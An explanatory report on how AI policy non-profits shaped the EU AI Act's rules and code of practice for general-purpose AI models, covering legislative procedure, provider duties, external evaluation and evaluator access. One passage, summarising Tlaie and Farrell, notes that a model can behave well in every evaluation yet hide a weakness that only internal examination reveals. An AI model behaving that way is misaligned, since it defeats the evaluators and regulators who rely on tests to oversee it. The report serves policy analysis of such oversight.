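# Policy research organizations in the drafting of the EU AI Act and its code of practice

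## How the EU makes rules for general-purpose AI and where outsiders can take part

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and binds companies that put AI on the EU market, wherever they have their headquarters. Most of its provisions concern AI systems with a particular use, such as screening job applicants, and the duties grow with the risk of that use. Chapter V instead covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The models behind ChatGPT are the best-known example.

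The European Commission's first proposal had no chapter on general-purpose AI models. Between 2021 and 2025, a small group of policy research organizations (non-profits that produce analysis and proposals to change policy) worked to bring these models into the law and to define the duties of the companies that make them. The group included the Future of Life Institute, The Future Society and SaferAI. These organizations later tried to shape the code of practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the law. AI companies, national governments, creators' associations and human rights groups also pressed for changes to the same texts, often in the opposite direction. All of them had to work within the EU's procedure, in which anyone can take part in some steps online but other steps are closed to outsiders.

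### From proposal to law

The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts and proposes laws. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council of the EU, which represents the governments of the 27 member states, can both amend a proposal. It becomes law only when both adopt the same text.

The Commission drafted the AI Act and published its proposal on 21 April 2021. Outside groups have their best chance of influencing a first draft before publication, through meetings with officials and public consultations. The Commission keeps its internal drafts confidential, but in 2020 it consulted the public on a white paper for the AI Act, a document that sets out options ahead of a law. Once a proposal is published, anyone can comment for at least eight weeks on the Commission's "Have your say" website, where the comments are public. By then the Commission has committed itself to a text, so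 the comments mostly inform the Parliament and the Council.

In the Council, diplomats from the member states go through the proposal line by line in a working party, and the government that holds the six-month rotating presidency writes the compromise drafts. These meetings are closed, and outsiders have no formal way to submit anything. A group that wants a change has to persuade a national ministry, or that country's mission in Brussels, to raise the point as its own. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, according to the database European Sources Online.

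Parliament is easier for outsiders to approach and follow. In committee, one or more members, called rapporteurs, write a draft report and negotiate compromises with members from the other political groups, called shadow rapporteurs. Any member can propose amendments, which Parliament publishes under the members' names. An outside group can therefore send draft wording to a sympathetic member's office and later check whether it appears in an amendment. Parliament streams its committee meetings, but rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs negotiate their compromises in private. The full Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act on 14 June 2023.

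In the trilogue that follows, small teams from Parliament, the Council presidency and the Commission meet to merge the two positions. They work from a table with four columns, one for each institution's text and one for the emerging compromise. They hold no public consultation and publish no minutes. The EU's General Court ruled in 2018, in *De Capitani v Parliament*, that Parliament cannot automatically treat the fourth column as confidential. But an access request takes weeks and negotiators can rewrite a compromise overnight, so in practice outsiders rely on leaks and respond with position papers, open letters and phone calls.

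The influence of papers written at this stage is hard to trace. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) cites a Future of Life Institute paper, written for the trilogue, that recommended including foundation models and generative AI in the category of general-purpose AI. The final Act uses the single general-purpose category, but the Council had already written "general purpose AI" into its text in 2022, so the match alone is weak evidence that the paper influenced the Act.

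Gstrein and colleagues describe general-purpose AI as one of the most controversial subjects of the trilogue. Negotiators settled it only at the end of a 36-hour session, on the night of 8 December 2023. They also added codes of practice for these models during the trilogue, the least public step in the procedure, although neither Parliament nor the Council had asked for them in its own position. Policy research organizations spent most of their effort in 2024 and 2025 on the resulting code.

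The remaining steps were formal. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Council approved it on 21 May, and the Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July.

The same procedure can run much faster. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, went from proposal to signature in under eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act. It still went through every step above, but small non-profits had far less time to prepare for each.

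### What the Act requires

Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a model or system and places it on the EU market. A downstream provider builds a product on someone else's model. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models.

Article 53 applies to all of these providers, and the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which carries the wording in force since July 2026, lists four duties:

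- Write technical documentation of the model, covering its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, keep it up to date, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
- Give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own obligations under the Act.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting the opt-outs of rights holders who do not want their works mined for data.
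- Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, following a template from the AI Office.

The training summary is the only document that providers must publish. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, as the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) notes.

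General-purpose models with "systemic risk" form the upper tier. Systemic risk, as defined on the *Article 55* page of artificialintelligenceact.eu (run by the Future of Life Institute), is a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and can spread at scale through the products that use them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Commission's examples include chemical and biological incidents, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

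The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can enter this tier. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). The second is for the Commission to decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. The Commission can also adjust the criteria through delegated acts, which are secondary legislation that it writes and that Parliament or the Council can block. Outside groups can therefore still argue to the Commission about which models belong in the tier long after the vote on the law.

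Under Article 55, providers in the upper tier must also evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intrusion. Most of the later disputes were over questions that the article, which is less than a page long, leaves open: which dangers a company must test for, who should run the tests, how much risk is acceptable, and what the company must do when a model exceeds that level.

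### Why a voluntary code carries legal weight

The legislators left these open questions to the code of practice. In *From Code to Compliance*, Soder and Prović (2025) explain the choice as a way to avoid both detailed rules that go out of date before they apply and vague rules that leave companies unsure how to comply. In EU product law, technical standards normally supply the detail, but they take years to write. The duties for general-purpose models were to apply from August 2025, so the code was to supply the detail in the meantime.

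Article 56 sets the rules for such codes. The AI Office organizes the drafting and may invite model providers and national authorities "to participate" in it. Civil society organizations, industry, academics and independent experts "may support the process", according to the text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 56 Codes of practice*. The Act therefore allows a non-profit to contribute but gives it no right to attend any particular meeting. *Article 56* also required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025. If no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself, which gave companies a reason to keep taking part.

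The AI Office had 13 independent experts, the chairs and vice-chairs, write the first code. They took written comments and held workshops with over 1,000 participants across successive drafts. The AI Office published the drafts, but to find out what a particular participant asked for, readers mostly depend on what that participant chose to release.

No company has to sign the result. The legal weight comes from Article 53(4), and from a matching paragraph in Article 55 for models with systemic risk. They leave a provider three ways to show that it complies:

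| What the provider follows | Legal effect |
|---|---|
| A European harmonized standard, once one exists | Authorities presume that the provider complies, as far as the standard covers the duty |
| The code of practice | The provider may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, without a presumption in its favor |
| Neither | The provider must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses |

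A company that signs the code can point to a document that the Commission has already found adequate, while other companies must show the AI Office, which organized the code, how they meet each duty. Soder and Prović expected companies that didn't sign to face closer scrutiny, which would make the code the practical route for most. Their view deserves attention partly because Prović is an official at the AI Office. It has held up so far, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, an official answer from 2026, reports that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed.

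The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral among the signatories, but Meta had not signed by January 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

Anyone who gets a sentence into the code can change what the largest AI companies do, with no further vote in Parliament or the Council. But the code achieves little if the companies refuse to sign it, and they knew this throughout the drafting.

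The legal status of codes has since changed slightly. Under the original Article 56, still posted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act (a binding decision on how to apply a law), giving it "general validity within the Union". The Digital Omnibus removed that power on the grounds that codes have "limited legal effect". The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its assessment. Article 53(4) still refers to an "approved" code, but according to the amending regulation's recitals, providers can rely on one that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

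The finished code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, has three chapters. The transparency chapter contains three measures and a standard form on which providers document their models. The copyright chapter has five measures, on matters such as how a company's web crawlers collect data. Following them satisfies the AI Act's copyright duty but does not guarantee compliance with copyright law, which the courts decide. Both chapters are for all providers, apart from the open-source exceptions. The safety and security chapter, by far the most contested among groups concerned with advanced AI, is only for providers of models with systemic risk, and its drafters expected it to cover five to 15 companies at a time. Those companies commit to writing a risk management framework, testing models at set points against risk thresholds they have defined in advance, securing the models against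 theft, and reporting to the AI Office. In certain circumstances they must also bring in independent external evaluators.

### Guidelines, standards and enforcement

Commission staff alone write the guidelines that explain who falls under the rules. They consulted the public in the spring of 2025 and published the guidelines that July. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, according to a Commission release reprinted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they show companies how the Commission, which supervises them, interprets the law.

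Committees of technical experts at European standardization bodies such as CEN and CENELEC draft the harmonized standards that will eventually replace the code. People usually join these committees through their national standards body. Soder and Prović point out that the European bodies allow limited public input and that participation fees can shut out smaller organizations. Company engineers whose employers pay for their time have an advantage. The code process was much cheaper for a small non-profit to join.

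Only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. For the first year, the Commission's AI Office could only talk to companies. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information and access to models, order companies to reduce risks, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The office says its first choice is still technical dialogue with companies.

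Outsiders have a smaller role at this stage than at any since the trilogue. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three reporting channels. Anyone can file a complaint about an AI system that the AI Office supervises. People who work with a provider of systems or models can report violations securely as whistleblowers, and downstream providers can report the company whose model they use. A policy research organization that suspects a breach of the rules on models does not clearly qualify for any of these channels, unless it can present the problem as one with an AI system. It can still write to the AI Office, publish its findings, or hope that the 60 members of the scientific panel act on them.

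The main dates are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 6 December 2022 | Council adopts its position |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position |
| 8–9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal in trilogue |
| 13 March and 21 May 2024 | Parliament, then Council, approve the final text |
| 12 July 2024 | Act appears in the Official Journal; in force from 1 August |
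| November 2024 to March 2025 | Chairs release three drafts of the code of practice |
| 2 May 2025 | Legal deadline for the code passes |
| 10 July 2025 | Commission publishes the final code |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models start to apply |
| November 2025 | Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus |
| 27 July 2026 | Omnibus on AI enters into force: main high-risk rules move to December 2027 and August 2028, dates for general-purpose models stay |
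| 2 August 2026 | Commission gains its enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models |

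## The organizations and the kind of work each chose

Six non-profits appear repeatedly in the history of the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models: the Future of Life Institute, The Future Society, SaferAI, Interface, the Centre for Future Generations and Pour Demain. All six wanted binding duties for the companies that build the most capable models. They chose different kinds of work, partly because none had the staff to follow the whole law, lobby 27 governments and write technical proposals at the same time.

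The Centre for Future Generations' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 35 full-time-equivalent staff, but their work covered biotechnology, neurotechnology and climate interventions as well as AI. At the other groups, the same few names appear repeatedly on the papers about the AI Act.

| Group | Origin and base | People on EU AI policy | Main concern | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2014, United States; office in Brussels | A few, including Mark Brakel, Risto Uuk and Tekla Emborg | Large-scale, extreme risks from powerful technologies | AI Act website and newsletter, consultation responses, open letters |
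| The Future Society | 2014, United States and Europe | A few, including Nicolas Moës, Toni Lorente and Amin Oueslati | Governance of advanced AI | Regulatory blueprints, expert meetings |
| SaferAI | France | Small team under founder Siméon Campos | Risk management at AI companies | Technical frameworks |
| Interface | Berlin; called Stiftung Neue Verantwortung until 2024 | A few; Lisa Soder led the technical AI work in 2025 | Technology policy in general | Policy briefs |
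| Centre for Future Generations | 2021; Brussels headquarters since 2023 | Part of a staff of 35 | Fast-moving technologies with few rules | Long reports, scenarios, briefings, events |
| Pour Demain | Switzerland | At least two; Jimmy Farrell is a co-lead | Safe development of general-purpose AI | Policy briefs on external evaluation, joint letters |

The Future Society combines written proposals with meetings. Its *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) proposed duties that grow with a model's capabilities. The group also runs the Athens Roundtable, which met in London in December 2025. According to The Future Society (2026), the morning sessions were plenaries, and the afternoon sessions were closed-door dialogues on "red lines" for AI and on preparing for serious incidents. SaferAI chose a narrower field, adapting risk management methods from older industries for AI developers.

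### The Future of Life Institute and its newsletter

The Future of Life Institute became widely known in March 2023, when it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Its European work had started earlier. Its *About us* page, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, lists two priorities for Europe: promoting beneficial AI and regulating lethal autonomous weapons. The Act exempts military uses, so only the first priority had much prospect there. Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, ran the institute's European policy before taking charge of its policy worldwide. Uuk had earlier researched trustworthy AI for the Commission.

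Alongside its advocacy, the institute publishes information that people on every side of the debate can use. Its website, artificialintelligenceact.eu, has the text of the Act, summaries and explainers, all free. It also sends out a newsletter every two weeks, and says it has published more than 100 issues since 2022 and has over 50,000 subscribers.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter* reads like a trade bulletin. Issue #115 (Uuk, 2026) reported on meetings of two bodies that advise the Commission, a consultation and its closing date, and press coverage of the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. It summarized an open letter from The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French group CeSIA in the same neutral tone as a *Financial Times* article.

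Officials, company lawyers and campaigners all need to know what happened in the past two weeks, but few of them would subscribe to a campaign bulletin. The newsletter makes the institute known to people who would never open its position papers. It gives the institute some say in what they notice, because an editor chooses which papers and letters to include. The editor has to show restraint, since the service is of little use once opponents stop trusting it. Its effect on the law is almost impossible to trace. A subscriber count measures reach but does not show whether anyone changed a vote or a draft. The institute describes the site as independent, but it also lobbies on the law that the site explains.

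### Interface: a map of risks, then a reading of the code

In July 2023, a month after Parliament adopted its position, Interface tried to clarify what rules for general-purpose AI should guard against. Maham and Küspert (2023), in *Governing General Purpose AI*, sorted the dangers into nine risks in three categories:

| Category | Risks | Why they arise |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | Discrimination and stereotypes; misinformation and privacy violations; accidents | Nobody, including the developers, can fully predict or control what a model does |
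| Misuse | Cybercrime; biosecurity threats; politically motivated misuse | The same abilities serve good and bad ends, and attackers can bypass safeguards or use open or stolen models |
| Systemic | Concentrated economic power and inequality; a few developers' values spreading everywhere; disruption when adoption outpaces society's ability to adapt | A handful of companies build the models, and much of the economy builds on them |

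Maham and Küspert argued for rules on the model itself because an application often inherits the weaknesses of the model underneath it, so one flaw can reach thousands of products. They therefore supported strong duties for providers in the AI Act. They also thought the problems they had listed were too varied for one law, and suggested education programs, redistribution, industrial policy, research funding and international agreements as well.

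Interface's map uses "systemic" differently from the Act. It classes help from a top model in making a biological weapon as misuse, while the Act treats it as a systemic risk. The Commission's examples of systemic risk, in turn, leave out inequality and concentrated economic power. Maham and Küspert left policymakers to set priorities among the nine risks, so the map was better suited to checking a draft for gaps than to deciding what to regulate first.

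By 2025 Interface was working on much narrower questions. During the last drafting round of the code, it published a joint statement with The Future Society on external evaluation. *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) argued that the code should require outside assessment of every covered model before deployment. A company would have been able to claim an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor.

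Soder and Oueslati argued that a company that tests its own product has a financial reason to find it safe, and they cited Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as warnings. They noted that EU law already requires outside checks on medical devices and machinery, as well as yearly audits of the largest online platforms. They also argued that independent assessment would help small European companies that build on large American models. A carmaker can demand certificates from its suppliers, but these companies have to accept a model as it is, and assessment would give them information they lack the bargaining power to demand. Soder and Oueslati asked the AI Office to accredit assessors and governments to help fund a market for their services.

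AI companies put more trust in their own testing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, accepts that outside assessors bring independence and expertise, but says they cannot replace internal teams, who know their systems best. Industry could also point to the Act's recital 114, which allows internal or external testing. The four-week search addressed the shortage of qualified assessors but not this legal objection. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge noted that the final code still required external evaluation, with exceptions, after earlier discussion of removing the requirement.

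A week after the Commission published the code, Soder and Prović assessed it mostly favorably. They argued that, apart from copyright, the code gives legal force to practices that governments and companies had already accepted in the G7's Hiroshima process and at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. It adds templates, deadlines and the threat of fines. If they are right, the complaint that the EU invented these duties on its own is much weaker.

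Soder and Prović also found gaps in the code. It requires "state of the art" safety mitigations without describing them. Earlier drafts had provisions to protect whistleblowers, but the final text only refers to an existing EU directive, which probably doesn't cover staff in the United States. They urged the AI Office to recruit from technology companies and research institutes, as the British government had done for its AI Security Institute, and to update the code on a fixed schedule.

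Their criticism of the Act's computing threshold is less convincing. They called the threshold crude because it caught about 33 models, when the code's drafters had expected five to 15 providers. But one provider can have several models above the threshold. The estimate on artificialintelligenceact.eu was 11 providers worldwide, within the range the drafters expected.

Because Prović works at the AI Office, the Commission had the right to review the paper for accuracy and sensitive information. Prović gave Interface an insider's knowledge, but the paper is unlikely to be blunt about the AI Office.

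### The Centre for Future Generations: enforcement and European capacity

The Centre for Future Generations has the widest remit of the six. It tries to help governments prepare for four technologies that develop faster than the rules for them, including AI.

Soon after the Council approved the AI Act in May 2024, the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Act* praised the EU for regulating general-purpose models directly despite strong lobbying against it. A company that builds on someone else's model has little control over how that model behaves, so rules for applications alone would put the burden on the wrong company. The think tank accepted the computing threshold as an imperfect method but the best available.

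Its main worry was enforcement. It thought the AI Office looked like existing Commission units under a new name, at a time when private companies paid up to ten times as much for technical staff. It proposed a foresight unit inside the office to follow trends in computing power and prepare for models that did not yet exist.

It also objected to how much the Act relies on companies' own reports. The think tank thought self-reporting was good enough for models of GPT-4's generation, with the AI Office able to step in afterward. For later models it wanted mandatory external evaluation, once before development and again before deployment. Assessors would check the company's protection against theft, its plans for keeping the model under control, and whether the model had dangerous abilities. The think tank argued that there is no settled science of AI safety for companies to grade themselves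 against, and that nobody can recall a stolen model. It also argued that a company that had spent $100 million on training GPT-4 could afford an assessor.

The essay warned that models released in 2025 or 2026 could bring new kinds of risk, and that has proved correct. Uuk reported that by November 2026 the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed in response. The think tank got only part of what it wanted on evaluation, since the code does not require outside evaluation before development begins.

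The Centre for Future Generations' most ambitious proposal, *Building CERN for AI*, was published in January 2025. It is a plan for a public research institution modeled loosely on the physics laboratory near Geneva, and has little to do with regulation. Program directors would have wide freedom to choose which outside teams to fund, while in-house staff would handle work that needed tighter security. EU and other European Economic Area countries would keep ultimate control, though partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada would also be members from the start. The think tank put the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years.

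The think tank based its plan on the argument that Europe will struggle to steer an industry located mostly elsewhere. The EU's existing "AI Factories" program allows at most €400 million of computing investment per site. That buys about 5,000 leading chips by the think tank's estimate, while OpenAI was building clusters of more than 100,000. The think tank also expected European companies to adopt AI faster if they could rely on it, so research on reliability would serve economic goals as well as safety.

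The think tank's annual report says the blueprint "helped move the idea to the top of the EU agenda". This is hard to assess because Commission President Ursula von der Leyen proposed such an institution on 18 July 2024, before the think tank published its first report on the idea that September, announced in the Centre for Future Generations' *How the “CERN for AI” idea could become Europe’s path to global leadership in AI* (2024). So the think tank did not put the idea on the agenda, though it may have kept it there and given it detail. The later results disappointed some supporters. *The European Commission is playing with words*, a commentary in Science|Business, argued that the Commission's initiatives fell far short of what was needed. In December 2025, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), the think tank's joint report with the research institute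 RAND Europe, widened the argument and called for a European preparedness plan for artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work.

The Centre for Future Generations drew its lessons on enforcement from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Its paper *Enforcement in an age of accelerated innovation* warned that a privacy complaint against OpenAI could take ten years to resolve if it followed the same course as an earlier one against Facebook. The paper recommended clearer laws, independent experts on the EU's digital boards, and regulators with more staff and enough independence to withstand pressure from companies and governments. In time, the AI Office could become the model for a single EU agency that enforces all digital law.

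The Centre for Future Generations now keeps a public database, last updated in September 2026, of enforcement actions against the largest technology companies under four EU laws. Its commentary covers much more than general-purpose models. Its *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) criticized the AI Act's exemption for military and national security uses and pointed out that the EU's law on online platforms does not cover standalone chatbots.

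### Pour Demain: what outside evaluators should be able to see

Pour Demain started with Swiss policy. Weblaw's *David Marti*, a profile of the group's AI policy lead, lists a 2023 study of AI in Switzerland's critical infrastructure. For its EU work, the group had Jimmy Farrell, who had worked on the AI Act in the secretariat of Parliament's internal market committee before he joined, according to Tech Policy Press' *Jimmy Farrell*.

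The group concentrated on how much access an external evaluator needs. In a "black-box" test, the evaluator sends prompts to a model and sees only the answers. Pour Demain considered this inadequate. Its policy brief for the code, as OpenMined's *Model Access for Evaluations* summarizes it, wanted evaluators to combine three kinds of access:

- Black-box access, through prompts and answers.
- "De facto white-box" access, which lets evaluators run tests on the model's internal workings without receiving a copy of the model.
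- "Outside-the-box" access, to information such as documentation of how the company trained and tested the model.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for secure access, had a stake in the subject because the brief cited its work with the British government's institute as one workable method.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025) explain the reasoning in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*. A model can behave well in every conversation an evaluator tries and still have a weakness that only an examination of its internals would reveal. Companies fear that deeper access will expose trade secrets or allow theft of the model, so Tlaie and Farrell devote much of the paper to security measures for remote evaluation. They also propose a mix of public and private assessors. They were right to focus on security, since a general appeal for transparency would not have answered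 the companies' most reasonable objection.

In 2026 the Commission consulted on draft rules on deeper access for its own evaluations. The Act lets it evaluate models through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The draft specified that this included the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Future of Life Institute (2026) supported the wording, arguing that some systemic risks do not show up in tests through an interface and that clear rules would prevent long court fights. The draft came close to what Pour Demain had wanted for evaluators in general, but several organizations had made the same case by then, so the similarity does not show who persuaded the Commission.

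During the code process Pour Demain also signed joint letters, and in August 2025 Farrell and Emborg wrote an explainer on the finished code for the Future of Life Institute's website. The group's interest later moved from writing rules to checking compliance. In the open letter of November 2026, it joined The Future Society and CeSIA in asking EU leaders to use the full range of penalties in the Act. It also wanted the EU to be able to verify what companies report about their computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations.

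### What a small group has to give up

A group with three people working on the AI Act has to leave most things undone. Interface put research first. Officials who keep lobbyists at a distance will read research, and an AI Office official would be unlikely to co-author a campaign document. But a map of nine risks doesn't provide the wording a negotiator needs to settle a compromise overnight. An advocate can supply that wording and press for it, though some readers will suspect that the conclusion came before the analysis. Most of the groups did some research and some advocacy. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, says it advocates for its proposals as well as analyzing the issues.

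Specializing let Pour Demain learn more about evaluators' access than almost anyone else in the debate. The code process also suited specialists, because each organization could send only one representative to each of the four working groups. But specializing is risky because the subject can be dropped from the text. If the chairs had dropped external evaluation in the final round, much of Pour Demain's work would have had no place in the code. A generalist can move to another topic, but has less to offer when officials ask for detail. Small teams also lose expertise when one person leaves. The December report by Negele and colleagues lists Soder, who co-wrote both of Interface's 2025 papers, as affiliated with RAND and Stanford.

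Coalitions make small organizations harder to ignore. In the joint statement on external evaluation, a Berlin think tank and an international non-profit made a single, precise demand. Larger coalitions usually have to be less precise. The 16 organizations and individuals that signed CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), a letter to the Commission about the third draft of the code, noted that each of them was arguing over the details separately and kept the letter to the concern they shared. A group that writes alone can be precise and can disagree with its allies, and its proposals are easier to compare with the law later.

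Private briefings leave little record. They let officials admit what they don't understand and test ideas they could not defend in public. The Centre for Future Generations calls itself a "back office to policymakers", and its annual report quotes a Norwegian member of parliament who said he had learned more about a new topic in half an hour with its staff than in any other meeting in 12 years. The centre selected this testimonial, which doesn't show what he did with what he learned. Publishing an argument exposes it to attack but also lets allies repeat it and officials cite it. The Future Society combines the two approaches in its roundtable, holding the discussion behind closed doors and publishing a report afterward.

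### Where they differ from rights groups

Rights groups worked on the same law but usually focused on different harms. Amnesty International's *Open Letter* against the Digital Omnibus warned about biometric identification and AI in schools, which are specific uses of AI. The six policy research organizations mostly started from the model and the capabilities it might develop. These concerns overlap, since Interface's map lists discrimination first and the Centre for Future Generations has called for a ban on automated decisions in migration.

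The two camps shared an interest in binding duties, outside scrutiny and a well-staffed regulator. They came closest to each other over the third draft of the code, in March 2025. That draft moved risks to fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images into an appendix of risks that companies could choose to consider. Loss of control, a central worry of the safety groups, stayed on the main list. The chairs argued that systemic risks must come from a model's most advanced capabilities, and that harms to rights arise more clearly in the products built on a model. The signatories replied that the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, and that a provider still has duties when a downstream company has them too.

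Pour Demain and The Future Society signed the letter alongside rights groups such as ARTICLE 19 and the children's organization 5Rights. The other four did not, though they may simply have been busy or not been asked. The list of risks also mattered to the two that signed because, as CDT and the other signatories pointed out, external evaluators would examine only the risks that a company had identified. A shorter list would therefore also weaken the outside scrutiny that both camps wanted.

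People from the two kinds of organization have since joined different advisory bodies. Nicolas Moës, who worked on The Future Society's 2023 blueprint, is a vice-chair of the scientific panel that advises the Commission. According to Uuk, the Act's broader Advisory Forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a rights group, as one of its two co-chairs in November 2026.

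## Getting general-purpose AI into the law, 2021–2022

The Commission built its 2021 proposal around the "intended purpose" of an AI system, the use its provider designed and advertised it for. The proposal classed hiring as a high-risk use, so the provider of a tool for ranking job applicants would have to meet a long list of requirements. This approach suited software with one job. But GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, could translate, answer questions, write advertisements or sort job applications, depending on what a customer did with it. It had no single intended purpose, so the high-risk rules did not cover OpenAI. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) compared regulating such systems through this law to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

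The Commission at first thought a definition of general-purpose AI unnecessary "as only high-risk use is regulated", according to Council minutes that Schyns (2023) quotes in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. On that logic, the law had no gap, because the company that put a model to a high-risk use would always be responsible.

That company could be a ten-person firm that builds a recruitment tool on GPT-3 and sells it to employers in Belgium. Under the 2021 proposal, the firm would be the provider of a high-risk system. It would have to document how the system works and show that the training data are complete and free of errors, but only OpenAI has those data. Researchers had already found that GPT-3 was biased against Muslims. If the tool ranked Muslim applicants lower as a result, the firm would be in breach because of a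 fault in a model it did not build and cannot retrain. The high-risk rules would not require OpenAI to help.

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (August 2021) asked the EU to account for the full range of present and future risks, and used GPT-3's bias as an example.

### Slovenia's exclusion and the institute's counterproposal

Slovenia, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2021, was the first to write general-purpose AI into the text. It explained why in a progress report that November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). If a general-purpose system ended up inside another company's product, the system's developer might have little or no influence over whether that product complied.

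Slovenia proposed a new Article 52a, under which selling or using a general-purpose system would not by itself bring anyone under the Act. Whoever gave the system a regulated purpose, or built it into a product with such a purpose, would count as the provider. Under the accompanying recital, which the digital policy group Open Future reproduced in *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), these systems should not be considered to have an intended purpose.

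This replaced the gap with an explicit exemption for the recruitment firm's supplier. But it also gave general-purpose AI a name and its own article, which other governments could now amend. According to the same progress report, several member states already wanted to reconsider how the Act divided responsibilities between companies.

The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), published in March, contained replacement articles that a negotiator could copy. The institute took its definition of a general-purpose system almost word for word from the Slovenian recital, including the list of examples from speech recognition to translation. Slovenia had used that list to say what the Act should leave out, and the institute used it to say what the Act should cover. It proposed three articles:

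- Article 4a would make providers meet the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and the other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible". They would also have to assess foreseeable misuse, give customers safety information, check regularly for new risks, and register their systems in an EU database.
- Article 4b would require a conformity assessment before release, which is a check that a product meets the legal requirements. A notified body, an independent organization that a government has approved for the task, would have to take part.
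- Article 4c would let several companies count as providers of the same system, so that a company adapting a model would take on duties without releasing the original developer from its own.

The institute argued that one flaw in a general-purpose system could spread to many products, as Interface did more than a year later. It said that checking the system once, at its source, would cost less than having every customer check it. It also pointed out that companies can put software to new uses much faster than the EU can pass new laws.

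The institute credited Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament, with an earlier version of its proposal to cover these systems by default. It credited the argument about the burden on small companies to ALLAI, a Dutch organization that works on responsible AI. ALLAI had also warned that a small company would depend entirely on its supplier's goodwill and have no redress if the supplier's system caused damage.

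The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*, dated May 2022, repeated the three articles and expanded the reasoning. It gave more space to surprising behavior, noting that GPT-3 was trained on human language but had unexpectedly learned to write simple computer programs. It also presented regulation as a way to keep small European companies competitive, since they might otherwise lose access to the best systems. In August the institute posted another version, still dated May and with the same demands. The French presidency had rewritten the Council text in the meantime.

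### France brings the developers in

On 13 May 2022 France, which had taken over the presidency in January, circulated a new draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022). It deleted Article 52a and inserted Articles 4a, 4b and 4c. If a general-purpose system "may be used" for a high-risk purpose or as part of a high-risk product, its developer would now have to manage risks, meet standards for training data, write technical documentation, provide instructions, and make the system accurate, robust and secure.

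General-purpose AI systems had no specific intended purpose, so the drafters wrote in Article 4b that references to "intended purpose" in the high-risk rules would, for these systems, mean their possible high-risk uses. The developer would also have to give companies like the recruitment firm the information they needed to comply, with protection for trade secrets.

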